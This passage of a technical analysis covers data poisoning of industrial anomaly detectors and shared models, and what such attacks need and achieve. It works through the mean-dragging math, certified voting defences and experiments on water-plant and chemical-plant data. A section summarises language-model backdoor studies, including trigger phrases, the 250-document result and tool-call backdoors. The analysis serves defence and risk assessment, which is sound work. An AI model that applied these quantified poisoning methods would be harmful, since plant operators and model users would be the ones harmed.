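The bigger problem for a plant is that the survey counts training data as alterable only if it comes from the internet. The invented waterworks takes none from there, so the survey would count none of its data as alterable, although all eleven roles in the table can alter some of it and two of those roles belong to outside companies. The survey also asked whether third parties could access the data, and respondents could answer "accessible", "under access control" or "not accessible at all". Most plants would presumably choose "under access control" for a vendor's maintenance connection, but Grosse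 and colleagues don't report that answer separately, so readers can't tell how common it was.

The researchers acknowledge several other limits. Respondents could report only the access they knew about, so real exposure may be higher. They came from many industries, including healthcare, cybersecurity and car-making, and the paper gives no separate results for utilities or factories. It includes little about employees who misuse their access or outsiders who have an employee's password. The researchers found no link between respondents' security knowledge and whether outsiders could access the training data, but only about 18 people reported such access, so the survey could easily have missed a link.

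The newer SANS surveys cover industrial sites, but the published results concern access to control systems rather than to training data. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reports that compromised credentials and identities shared between business and plant systems were one of the two most common types of incident, tied with ransomware at 31 per cent. Anyone who steals the shared login in the invented plant can do everything it permits, including editing the historian. Muncaster also reports that a third of organisations are using AI or automation to make up for possible staff shortages, most often to detect threats and anomalies in real time. More plants are therefore likely to acquire models that learn from plant data. Only a fifth of organisations have a fully working programme for managing risks from outside suppliers.

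## How much access an attacker needs in theory

Removing excess permissions makes a model safer only if an attacker with less access can do less damage. Kloft and Laskov calculated how much less damage such an attacker can do to a simple detector, introduced earlier, that flags any record more than a radius $r$ from the mean of its training records. Most plants would want a subtler detector, but the effect of each poisoned record on a mean is simple enough to work out by hand.

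### Dragging the mean

Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept a record $\mathbf{A}$ that lies outside the radius. The detector flags $\mathbf{A}$ and learns only from records it accepts, so sending $\mathbf{A}$ repeatedly has no effect. The attacker does better to send records that just pass, and the best choice each time is $\mathbf{c} + r\mathbf{a}$, the point on the edge of the accepted region in the direction of $\mathbf{A}$. Here $\mathbf{c}$ is the current mean and $\mathbf{a}$ is the unit vector pointing from the original mean towards $\mathbf{A}$.

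In the version that Kloft and Laskov solve exactly, each new record $\mathbf{x}$ gets a weight of $1/n$ and the old mean keeps the rest:

$$\mathbf{c}' = \mathbf{c} + \frac{1}{n}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{c}).$$

For the attacker's record, $\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{c}$ equals $r\mathbf{a}$, so the mean moves by $r/n$. The accepted region moves with it, and the next record can push just as hard. After $i$ records the mean has moved, measured in radii, by

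$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}.$$

If $n$ is 495,000, about the number of records in SWaT's normal week, and one record arrives each second, an attacker who controls the whole stream can move the mean by one radius in just under six days. A much smaller shift may be enough. Kloft and Laskov found that 20 kinds of attack on web servers lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the boundary.

A detector that stores its last $n$ records discards the oldest one when a new one arrives, instead of subtracting a fraction of the current mean. Kloft and Laskov call the two rules "essentially equivalent". Under both, the mean's displacement grows linearly in the long run, but discarding the oldest record makes the detector somewhat easier to attack. The first records to leave are honest ones near the original mean, so replacing one with a poisoned record moves the mean by more than $r/n$. From the update rule, the mean's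 displacement after $i$ poisoned records is $(1+1/n)^i - 1$ radii during the first window, reaching about 1.72 radii after $n$ records. The mean's speed then settles at roughly two radii per window.

Other ways of choosing which record to discard don't help much. Discarding one at random again gives $i/n$ on average. Kloft and Laskov simulated discarding the record most similar to the new one, which keeps the window varied, with 100 records and up to 100 columns. The mean still moved at a steady rate, which increased with the number of columns, and with many columns this rule was less secure than the simple one.

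Keeping every record does change the picture. The $k$-th poisoned record now has a weight of only $1/(n+k)$, where $n$ is the number of records at the start, so

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right).$$

A displacement of $D$ radii therefore requires at least $n(e^{D}-1)$ records. Two radii take $6.4n$ records instead of $2n$, and five take $147n$ instead of $5n$. The protection is weak when the attacker needs only a small shift. A tenth of a radius takes $0.105n$ records instead of $0.1n$. Keeping all the records also slows the detector's response to legitimate drift. A detector that weighs ten years of records equally will hardly adapt to a new pump, and Kloft and Laskov accept that keeping everything defeats the purpose of updating. A long but finite window is a compromise that slows both the attacker and the response to legitimate drift.

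### Supplying only a share of the records

So far the attacker has controlled everything. Now let each arriving record come from the attacker with probability $\nu$ and from honest operation otherwise, with honest records averaging to the original mean. In radii, the attacker pushes the mean forward by $\nu/n$ per step on average. The honest records pull it back by $(1-\nu)/n$ times the distance it has already moved. Together,

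$$E(D_{i+1}) = E(D_i) + \frac{1}{n}\Big[\nu - (1-\nu)\,E(D_i)\Big].$$

The pull grows with the displacement and the push does not, so at some distance they balance. Setting the bracket to zero puts that distance at

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu},$$

and the expected displacement approaches it from below without ever passing it.

| Attacker's share of records, $\nu$ | Ceiling on expected displacement | Records needed to reach nine-tenths of the ceiling |
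|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 radii | $2.4n$ |
| 20% | 0.25 radii | $2.9n$ |
| 50% | 1 radius | $4.6n$ |

An attacker who controls all the training records eventually succeeds, whatever the target. With a 20 per cent share, the expected displacement never exceeds a quarter of a radius, however long the attack lasts. A plant can therefore measure how much protection it gains by restricting access. For a given dangerous event, an engineer can measure how many radii $D$ it lies beyond the boundary and calculate the smallest share of records with which an attacker could expect to hide it, $D/(1+D)$. For an event a quarter of a radius outside, that share is 20 per cent. If no person or account can supply more than 5 per cent, the plant has a fourfold margin for that event. Cutting an attacker's share by 90 per cent, from 50 to 5 per cent, reduces the maximum expected displacement by about 95 per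 cent.

For the 20 web attacks, Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker must control at least 5.5 to 15.2 per cent of the records, depending on the attack. They then simulated an attack with a minimum of 15.2 per cent, which failed when the attacker controlled 14 per cent of the records and succeeded at 16 per cent. The theory is therefore accurate on real web traffic for the detector it describes.

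Some of its assumptions fit a plant less well. The ceiling applies to the average over many attempts, so a single attempt may exceed it by chance, although the variation shrinks as the window grows. The ceiling also assumes that the mean of the honest records doesn't drift. If the process drifts towards the attacker's target, those records no longer counteract the attack.

Kloft and Laskov also assume at first that the detector accepts every honest record. In practice, a moving boundary leaves some honest records outside, and each rejected one raises the attacker's share of what the detector learns. They deal with this by having someone watch the false-alarm rate. If it exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the system goes back to a safe model and stops learning. The ceiling then becomes

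$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With false alarms limited to 0.5 per cent, which was workable on the study's data, an attacker with 5 per cent of the records can expect to move the model by at most 0.058 radii, and one with 20 per cent by at most 0.256. The limit has little downside, but a plant has to be willing to stop the model learning when false alarms rise, even though that is the usual reason for retraining.

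The ceiling in the table also assumes that the attacker's records are scattered at random among the honest ones. An intruder who controls a plant's data for eighteen days supplies only 5 per cent of the year's records. But if the detector's training window is one week, the intruder has full control for more than two and a half windows and can move the mean by about 2.6 radii, nearly fifty times the ceiling. A plant should therefore calculate the attacker's share of the records over one training window rather than over a year.

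### One sensor in every record

An attacker who has taken over a level transmitter alters every record, so the share $\nu$ is 1, $\nu/(1-\nu)$ has no finite value, and there is no ceiling. A rule that nobody may supply more than 5 per cent of the records doesn't stop this attacker, who supplies about 2 per cent of each record.

The attacker is still weaker than someone who writes whole records. They can move the mean only along the level's axis, and the honest values in the other columns already put each record some distance from the mean. If that distance is $s$, the false level can differ from the mean level by at most $\sqrt{r^2 - s^2}$. With $s$ at $0.8r$, this limit is $0.6r$, so the mean moves by $0.6\,i/n$ radii instead of $i/n$. The shift is slower but also has no upper limit.

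Monitoring the false-alarm rate doesn't help here. It detects poisoning when honest records begin to fall outside the boundary, but this attacker can choose each false level so that the record stays inside. Doing so requires a good guess at the other sensors' values. Kloft and Laskov assume throughout that the attacker has full knowledge of the data and the model, on the grounds that someone who can listen to the same traffic can train nearly the same model.

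Bose, Lessard and colleagues (*Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, 2025) extended this kind of analysis to attackers who watch a model as it learns and adapt to it. They compute a proven upper limit on the damage for two kinds of model, one that estimates a mean and one that separates two classes with a straight boundary. To limit the damage, they add noise during learning or pull the estimate towards zero, and they choose the strength by weighing ordinary accuracy against the worst case. Their attacker must pick values from a fixed set, whereas the region of accepted values in Kloft and Laskov's analysis moves with the mean.

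They also assume that only a fixed fraction of records is poisoned. In the simplest example from Bose and colleagues, the attacker sends the same false value $z$ every time, and the defence pulls the estimate towards zero with strength $\sigma$. The estimate then settles at $z/(1+\sigma)$. The defence would shrink an honest value by the same factor. The fixed set still limits the attacker, for instance through a rule that rejects any reading from LIT101 outside its operating range and that retraining can't change.

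### Defences that take a vote

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change a given prediction. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) sort the training records into $k$ separate groups, train one model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. Each record's group depends only on its own content, so changing one record cannot move another into a different group. Adding or deleting a record therefore changes at most one vote.

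Suppose 81 of 101 models vote "normal" and 20 vote "abnormal". Thirty added records could change at most 30 votes, leaving 51 for "normal" and 50 for "abnormal", so the prediction would stay "normal" whatever those records contained. Altering an existing record counts as a deletion and an addition, so the proof covers only 15 altered records.

More groups allow a larger guarantee, up to $k/2$ changes, but leave each model with less training data. With 60,000 images of handwritten digits split into 3,000 groups, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test predictions against up to 509 additions or deletions. The models' combined vote was correct on 93 per cent of the test images, although each model alone was right only about half the time. On 50,000 small photographs, which are harder to classify, the guarantee covered up to nine changes and the vote was correct 70 per cent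 of the time.

These numbers are small for a plant that stores a record every second. Even the 509 changes amount to about four minutes of altered readings, less than the single twelve-minute falsification of LIT101 in SWaT. The guarantee gives no protection against someone who falsifies a sensor all month, because every group then contains false levels and every model may vote wrongly.

Better versions of partition voting probably won't close that gap. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture about the limits of such defences is right, partition voting with the most data-efficient models is already within a constant factor of the best possible result. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains stronger guarantees by using knowledge of the individual models, especially when there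 are few groups, but only against changed labels. Those guarantees could help a plant that is worried about its annotators, but they don't cover false readings from its transmitters.

Dividing the data differently is more promising. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) shows that the proof needs only a set of items where poisoning one item affects only one group. The items don't have to be independent, or even be records. A plant can easily break this condition by accident. Many detectors learn from short overlapping stretches of readings, so one second of false readings appears in several stretches. If those stretches land in different groups, that second can change several votes. Keeping each day's readings in the same group would avoid most of the problem.

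*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) divides the data by time. In the simplest version, each month's data trains one model and the latest 24 models vote. An attack that lasts three months can affect only three votes, even if it poisons every record in those months. This does answer the objection about the single sensor, as long as the tampering is short compared with the period the models cover.

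The method was tested on about 192,000 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which a model had to sort into 41 categories. For a sizeable share of the headlines, the guarantee covered attacks lasting as long as six to nine months. Most plants that retrain monthly could adopt the method with little extra work, since they already train one new model a month and would only have to keep the old ones. Including old models reduced accuracy only slightly on the headlines, but a detector trained before a plant replaced its main pump might misjudge the new conditions and vote for an alarm every day until it dropped out of the 24 models.

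The proof also requires that the attacker cannot set timestamps. An attacker who can only append false readings through a transmitter usually can't, because the historian records the time. The guarantee fails against an attacker with edit access, who can rewrite two years of history in an afternoon and poison all 24 models.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, which gives each small model its own columns, most directly addresses the case of a single compromised sensor. They describe it as the transpose of Levine and Feizi's method. The guarantee covers a certain number of sensors and holds even if every value from them is false, in training and in use. On a weather dataset with 128 columns, where predictions within 3°C counted as correct, the typical guarantee covered four columns. Accuracy was 76 per cent at that setting, compared with 85 per cent when the method was set to protect against only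 one. On house prices, protecting against three columns instead of one reduced accuracy from 85 to 66 per cent.

For a plant, the larger drawback may be that separate models can no longer compare related sensors. If one model receives the tank level and another receives the inflow, neither can check the two readings against each other. Engineers could keep related sensors together, but one false sensor would then distort the model that uses the whole group.

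The main version of the proof also assumes honest labels. A rule that keeps only records without an alert could break the proof less obviously, because the owner of one sensor could trigger alerts to control which rows reach all the models, and so influence every vote.

*TimeGuard* (2026), a defence for models that forecast time series, also works sensor by sensor. It remained effective in tests where the attacker had poisoned all the channels, and it made ordinary forecasts on weather data about 3 per cent more accurate. The tests covered only particular attacks, so unlike a certificate, they don't rule out a better attack.

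### The 250-document result

How much an attacker can achieve against the mean-based detector depends on the share of records that are poisoned. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that attacking a language model takes a roughly constant number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until a trigger phrase appears in its input and then write gibberish. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger, and several hundred random word fragments.

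With 250 such documents the backdoor worked at every model size, and with 100 it did not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, to teach a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

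The contrast probably arises because every clean record affects the same mean the attacker is trying to shift, whereas clean documents almost never contain the trigger and so rarely train the model to ignore it. Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples that failed to produce a backdoor alone could produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. From the clean examples, the model learns to limit the odd behaviour to inputs that contain the trigger.

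The result implies that a plant fine-tuning a language model on maintenance logs to suggest repairs shouldn't count on a long archive to dilute a few bad entries. A technician or contractor who writes five work orders a day writes 250 in ten working weeks, so an account with ordinary append access could plausibly supply enough poisoned entries. The number of entries one account can add before anyone reviews them is a better measure of the plant's exposure than the percentage of the archive they make up.

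The figure of 250 doesn't apply to all backdoors. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and later experiments with other behaviours gave very different counts. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), 20 to 50 poisoned examples were enough to make a fine-tuned model begin its answer to a request containing the trigger with "Sure". *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a model secretly call a software tool. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes an attempt to plant harmful actions during a model's initial training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the trigger worked on at most 1.4 per cent of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

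Maintenance logs also differ from the text in these experiments. The poisoned documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens (word fragments), far longer than most work orders. In the fine-tuning tests, the attacker wrote both the request and the answer. At a plant, a technician might describe the fault and an engineer recommend the repair, in which case neither could easily plant a backdoor alone. The attacker also has to get the trigger phrase into the finished model's input, which anyone who still writes work orders can do by including it in a new one.

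A backdoor may also fade. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training data. They did not test whether such backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models receive.

The study also does not cover detectors that learn from tank levels and flows, where the data contain no text or trigger phrase. Whether the share or the number of false readings matters more for these detectors probably depends on the model. A mean combines all the readings it receives, but a neural network can learn an exception for a rare combination of readings without changing the rest of its behaviour.

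## What experiments on industrial detectors have shown

The calculations for a mean do not show how easily an attacker could poison a neural network. Several teams have tested this with recorded or simulated plant data, but not on an operating plant. Their results differ in large part because they gave their attackers very different access, from one false sensor to the whole training archive.

### One false sensor

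Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to poison an autoencoder trained on SWaT data. Their attacker controls one sensor, knows the detector and its retraining schedule, and has to avoid triggering alerts, because the plant retrains only on readings that didn't trigger any.

The researchers chose ten SWaT attacks that involve a falsified sensor. They left out five others because the sensors involved had behaved too differently in the normal week for the detector to model them well. They looked for poison that would make the detector accept each attack without raising alerts on normal data. One method moved the false readings from normal operation towards the attack in steps small enough for the detector to accept. The other estimated how a change in the poison would alter the retrained detector, and adjusted the poison accordingly.

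Neither method could hide any of the ten attacks at its recorded size. Most of the false values were far outside the range of the training data. On a scale where the training data run from 0 to 1, one attack set a tank level to 1.814, and the attacks on a flow meter reached a magnitude of 22.6. When the researchers scaled the attacks down, four of them escaped detection. One of these needed no poisoning because it was now too small to cross the detection threshold. The other three needed one or two poisoned stretches, and failed again when the detector also monitored two related signals, such as the states of a valve and a pump. The researchers concluded that detectors of this kind are hard to manipulate.

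A year later, in 2021, Kravchik and colleagues, working with Biggio, got nearly the opposite result. They gave the attacker the same access and hid most of seven attacks. The 2021 paper does not cite the earlier one, so readers have to infer the reason for the difference from the two studies' designs.

The most likely reason is that the attacks changed. The team dropped the three that falsified a pressure or flow sensor, including the most extreme ones, and kept seven that falsified a tank level. They also stopped using the recorded attack data, which contain the false levels but not the true ones, and simulated the attacks by altering normal data. The largest change was now equal to the full range of the training data, so a false level could end at a value the tank had actually reached. It is probably easier to teach a detector to accept a familiar level at the wrong time than a level it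 has never seen. Tests on artificial waves support this explanation, since in both studies the attacker could hide larger changes when the false values stayed within the wave's normal range.

Monitoring more signals no longer did much to prevent poisoning. In 2020, monitoring four signals had blocked it for two attacks on the first tank. The 2021 detector covered the same four signals, but one or two poisoned samples were enough to hide each attack.

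The next table gives the number of samples the stepwise method needed. Each column heading is a sequence length, which is the number of consecutive time steps the detector examines together.

| False reading in the simulated attack | 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tank, level rises slowly* | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| First tank, level set high | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| First tank, level set very low | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |
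| Third-stage tank, level set very high (attack 7) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| Third-stage tank, level set very high (attack 32) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Third-stage tank, level falls slowly* | 3 | failed | failed | failed |
| Fourth-stage tank, level set low* | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |

*With a detection threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.2.

The first method failed to hide only one attack, and only at the stricter threshold. At the usual threshold, one or two poisoned samples hid either of the slow changes at every sequence length, because the detector barely picked up those changes even without poisoning. A failure means only that the method found no poison that worked within 300 rounds of computation. The second method did somewhat worse. It never hid the attack on the fourth-stage tank, and it failed on one of the first-tank attacks at the longest sequence length.

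Each sample must contain enough readings to cover at least one full cycle of the signal, such as a tank filling and emptying, or the detector would detect the break in the pattern. In their tests on artificial waves, Kravchik and colleagues made each attack last 8 per cent of a cycle, to match SWaT. At that ratio, a twelve-minute attack implies a cycle of about two and a half hours, so an attacker would need at least three and a half days of false readings to supply 35 samples.

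Waiting for retraining could take far longer. The stepwise method works because the detector has already learned from the previous samples when the next one arrives. According to the team, an attacker who doesn't know the schedule would space the samples further apart than the longest likely retraining period. In a plant that retrains every month, an attack that needs eight samples could therefore take eight months, and one that needs 35 could take almost three years. With daily retraining, 35 samples would take five weeks. Frequent retraining gives an attacker with a single false sensor more opportunities with the same access.

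The attacker also has limited time. The team found that with unlimited time they could make the detector accept almost any attack on the artificial waves, but they doubt that anyone could do this in practice, because normal drift in the process would gradually undo the poisoning and operators might notice a sensor that had been wrong for months. Large attacks on these waves often required several times as much poisoned data as original training data.

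Computation time seems a smaller obstacle. Each round took 28 to 84 seconds on a rented cloud server, so 300 rounds would take at most about seven hours. The team considers that too slow for real-time poisoning, but an attacker with a month until the next retraining would have enough time.

### A plant that reacts to false readings

Both studies altered recorded data, so a false tank level could not affect the pumps and valves as it would in a working plant. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to a plant that reacts to false readings.

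They first repeated the original kind of test on two other water datasets, one from a simulated city distribution network and one from a scaled-down distribution testbed. With the stepwise method, hiding the chosen attacks took one to eight samples on the simulated network and one to three on the testbed, although the method failed on the testbed at the longest sequence length. The 2021 result therefore does not depend on SWaT alone.

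The reacting plant is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have long used to compare control methods. Twenty controllers use its 41 measurements to adjust 12 valves and other settings. The attacker again falsifies one sensor's readings, this time to force a shutdown. To make the cause harder to find, the shutdown has to begin in another part of the plant, after the false readings have ended.

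This was difficult because the controllers corrected small and medium disturbances, while large ones triggered the safety system at once. The same false reading could stop the plant or do nothing, depending on when it began. Poisoning made timing still harder because the plant shut down more easily after receiving poisoned readings, so the attacker could stop it before the detector was sufficiently poisoned. Each false reading also disturbed other measurements, which could cause the detector to raise an alert.

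To deal with this, the team trained two extra models for each attack. The first predicted how the other measurements would respond to a false reading, and the second predicted whether the plant would shut down. Both learned from many simulated attacks. The shutdown models had F1 scores between 0.75 and 1, so the team could not predict every shutdown even with a simulator.

With these models, the stepwise method hid all four attacks, after 11, 5, 4 and 4 poisoned samples. Before poisoning, the detector raised 73 to 349 alerts per attack. Afterward, it raised none for three of the attacks and 71 for the fourth, but only immediately before the shutdown, too late for operators to respond. The team did not use the other poisoning method here because its results were too erratic.

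The team searched extensively for attacks that would work on this plant, so its four successes out of four don't amount to a success rate of 100 per cent. The experiment does show that controlling one sensor can be enough if the attacker also understands the plant very well. An engineer or system integrator with an accurate simulator of the plant could rehearse hundreds of shutdowns, which an outsider who has tampered with a flow meter cannot do on the real equipment. Such a simulator is therefore valuable to an attacker even though it gives no write access to training data.

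### An attacker who doesn't know the model

In the experiments above, the attacker knew the detector exactly. On artificial waves, Kravchik and colleagues also tested an attacker who was wrong about the detector. They designed poisoned data for their autoencoder and used it on a convolutional network, which looks for patterns by sliding small filters along the readings. The attack failed in all 70 trials.

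That number makes the second model look safer than it was. The 70 trials included some in which the poison had not worked on the autoencoder either. The poison also reduced the convolutional network's error on the attack by about as much as the autoencoder's. The convolutional network's error stayed above the threshold, but more poison might have brought it below.

Smaller mistakes about the model hindered the attacker less. The team kept the autoencoder but changed its optimiser, the method that adjusts the network during training. The poison still worked in 13 cases with one alternative optimiser and in 9 with another. The paper gives these as 40 and 28 per cent of 32 successes against the original detector. However, its table of individual results contains only 16, so the team seems to have counted each success twice. The correct rates would then be 81 and 56 per cent, which suggests that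 keeping the optimiser secret offers little protection.

Poison built for short sequences usually worked on detectors that used longer ones, but poison built for long sequences mostly failed on detectors that used shorter ones. In these trials, the team added all the poison samples to the training data at once. In a plant that checks each sample before retraining, wrongly guessing the detector's sequence length would probably be a bigger problem for the attacker.

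Kloft and Laskov argued that an attacker who can observe the same data could train nearly the same model. These trials suggest that the attacker would at least need to choose the right type of neural network. A plant therefore gains some protection by not publishing which detector it uses, though an equipment maker that sells the same detector to many plants can hardly keep that secret.

In *Demonstrating Data Poisoning Attacks on ML Models with Multi-Sensor Inputs*, Maisuria, Ohsita and Murata (2024) studied an attacker who knows the model and controls several sensors in SWaT's fifth stage but cannot see the rest of the plant. The target model covered 13 signals and detected five of seven attacks before poisoning. More poisoned readings lowered its anomaly scores during attacks, but the poison that weakened the detector most was also the easiest to detect. The work is a short student presentation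 and doesn't establish how much damage an attacker could do while staying unnoticed.

### Adding attack records to stored data

An attacker who can change the stored training data avoids most of these difficulties. Ozbek and colleagues assume this kind of access in their August 2026 benchmark. Their attacker knows the general pipeline but not the detector's parameters, and puts records of attacks into the data that the plant treats as normal without having to get them past an existing detector.

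The team trained 11 detectors on SWaT data and contaminated the training set in three ways. They added randomly chosen attack records, added the attack records closest to the average normal record, or added random noise to some normal records. The added or altered records amounted to between 1 and 10 per cent of the clean training set. For most detectors, the clean set came from a pool of about 277,000 normal records, so 1 per cent is roughly 2,770 records, or 46 minutes of readings.

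| Detector | What makes a record look abnormal | F1 with clean data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | A network reconstructs its 30-step sequence badly | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| LOF | It lies in a sparser area than its neighbours do | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| ABOD | The angles between it and nearby records vary little | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| AE | A network reconstructs the single record badly | 0.867 | 0.302 |
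| KNN | Its fifth-nearest training record is far away | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| SVM | It falls outside a boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | The main directions of variation describe it badly | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| HBOS | Its individual values are rare | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| CBLOF | It is far from the large clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| IForest | A few random splits separate it from the rest | 0.733 | 0.000 |
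| MCD | It is far from a centre estimated with outliers removed | 0.726 | 0.126 |

Random injection of just 1 per cent sharply reduced the F1 scores of several of the best detectors. LSTM-AE fell from 0.881 to 0.440, LOF from 0.876 to 0.398, and ABOD from 0.874 to 0.305. PCA's score fell by at most 0.045 under any of the 12 combinations of method and amount.

Detectors that compare a record with its neighbours are more affected than PCA because a few attack records in the training data give later records from the same attack close neighbours, which makes them look normal. The number of honest records elsewhere makes little difference. PCA summarises all the records together, so a small number of bad ones changes it less. Similarly, a language model can learn a backdoor from a fixed number of documents, while the effect on a mean depends on the share of bad records.

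Of the two neural networks, LSTM-AE had lost half its score at 1 per cent contamination, while the simpler AE declined gradually to its lowest score, about 0.566, at 10 per cent. Knowing that a detector is a neural network is therefore not enough to predict how much contamination it can tolerate.

The experimental design probably exaggerates the damage to the neighbour-based detectors. For every detector except LSTM-AE, the team split the records at random into training and test sets, so almost identical records from consecutive seconds of an attack could end up in the poisoned training set and the test set. This is a fair test of an attacker who can insert records of the exact attack planned for later, but it is too pessimistic for a plant that has accidentally stored data from a different attack.

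The design is optimistic about the detection threshold, which the team chose anew after each contamination using clean, labelled data that included known attacks. Few plants have such data, and someone who can edit the training archive may be able to edit the validation records too. A plant that set its threshold on contaminated records could do worse than these results suggest.

At low amounts, adding the attack records closest to normal generally did less harm than random injection, but at 10 per cent it severely damaged LOF, KNN and ABOD. The noise had almost no effect, but Ozbek and colleagues tested it at only one strength. It was small compared with each sensor's usual variation and had no consistent direction. An attacker would be more likely to push a reading steadily one way, so the result is weak evidence that detectors can tolerate a deliberately miscalibrated transmitter.

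PCA was stable under contamination, but with clean data it missed 31 per cent of the attack records, compared with 20 per cent for LSTM-AE. IForest did no worse with contaminated data, but it missed 42 per cent even when the data were clean. Changing from LSTM-AE to PCA lowers F1 by about 0.07 if the data are clean and raises it by at least 0.33 if they contain 1 per cent random attack records. On F1 alone, PCA is therefore the better choice if the chance of such contamination is above about 17 per cent. This comparison is only approximate because the team tested LSTM-AE on sequences in time order and PCA on single records.

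PCA can still be vulnerable to poisoning. The benchmark's attacker did not design the poison for a particular detector, and Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers distorted PCA-based detectors. All the results also come from one small water plant, and the team tuned some detectors much more thoroughly than others, so the individual scores could easily change elsewhere. The finding that a detector's score on clean data does not predict its score on contaminated data seems more likely to hold.

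Comparing the benchmark with the single-sensor experiments suggests that an attacker who can write to stored records needs much less knowledge. The attacker who falsified one sensor's readings had to know the model, predict the plant's response and wait for retraining, while the one with access to the archive needed only some attack records and a way to get them accepted as normal.

### Models shared between companies

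Federated learning lets companies train a shared model without showing one another their data. Each company trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting model updates to a server, which combines them. Any member can therefore alter the shared model by changing its own training data, which the others can't inspect.

In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) tested data poisoning on a detector for water plants. They divided the SWaT dataset's record of normal operation among ten simulated sites and let an attacker control three. The attacker replaced a quarter of the rows at those three sites, or 7.5 per cent of all training rows, with recorded attacks and then gave the attack rows extra weight during training.

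With ordinary averaging, the shared detector's recall on the targeted attacks (the share of their records that it flagged) fell by 11.7 percentage points. Its overall F1 score didn't fall, because normal operation made up 88 per cent of the test data and the attacker had targeted only a few attacks.

More cautious ways of combining the updates helped only partly. When the median of each parameter was used, recall still fell by 4.2 to 6.2 points, depending on the attack. Krum, a rule that keeps the one update closest to its neighbours, rejected every malicious update, but recall still fell by 9.2 points, presumably because Krum also discarded the updates from the other honest sites.

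The attack failed on the water distribution testbed, where the same kind of poisoning never reduced recall by as much as one point. The data for the ten SWaT sites came from different periods at a single plant, so the sites resemble a utility with several identical plants more than a group of different companies. If the honest members varied more, a dishonest one might be harder for the server to detect.

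*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in a predictive maintenance model. Four imaginary operators used data from a NASA simulation to train a shared model that estimates how long an engine will last and classifies its faults. One compromised operator planted a backdoor that hid a failure when certain sensor values appeared. The backdoor worked in 94.9 per cent of cases under ordinary averaging, and the model's accuracy on normal data did not change significantly.

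How well the defences worked depended heavily on the number of dishonest members. When two of the four operators colluded, taking the median of the updates or trimming extreme ones protected the model no better than plain averaging. Krum was the only method tested that still worked. Each member of a consortium of four has a quarter of the influence, so such a consortium may need to check its members more carefully than a consortium of forty.

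Electricity suppliers face a similar problem with customers' smart meters. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a survey of attacks on power grids, describes experiments in which poisoned meter data fooled detectors of electricity theft. In other experiments, poisoning weakened detectors of disruptions in smart metering.

Some research on forecasting models assumes the attacker has far more access than a customer does. In *BadTime* (2025), the attacker runs the outside platform where the victim trains its model, and so can change both the data and the training procedure. The attacker later triggers the false forecast by tampering with a few sensors or smart meters. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) gives the attacker the full training dataset but no knowledge of the model. These assumptions fit a dishonest cloud provider or data supplier. A household with one meter would control only a tiny part of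 the training data, so the success of these attacks is little evidence of what it could do alone.

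## Whether an attacker with this access would choose to poison

The experiments show that someone with the right access can poison an industrial detector, at least in recorded or simulated data. They don't show that anyone would bother. An intruder who can falsify a tank level for eight months could probably overflow the tank on the first day, and a sceptic can build a good argument on that:

1. To poison a model, an attacker needs write access to its training inputs.
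2. Anyone with that access could damage the plant directly.
3. Direct damage is quicker and more likely to succeed.
4. Poisoning therefore adds little to the risk that the plant already faces.

Poisoning requires write access by definition. The argument that an attacker with this access would do direct damage instead depends on whether the access allows direct damage and whether direct damage would serve the attacker better.

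### Time, knowledge and luck

Grosse and colleagues assume that attackers act only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Poisoning has drawbacks that sabotage doesn't, because the attacker has to understand the model and the plant, wait for retraining, and hope that nobody replaces the sensor or notices the false readings in the meantime.

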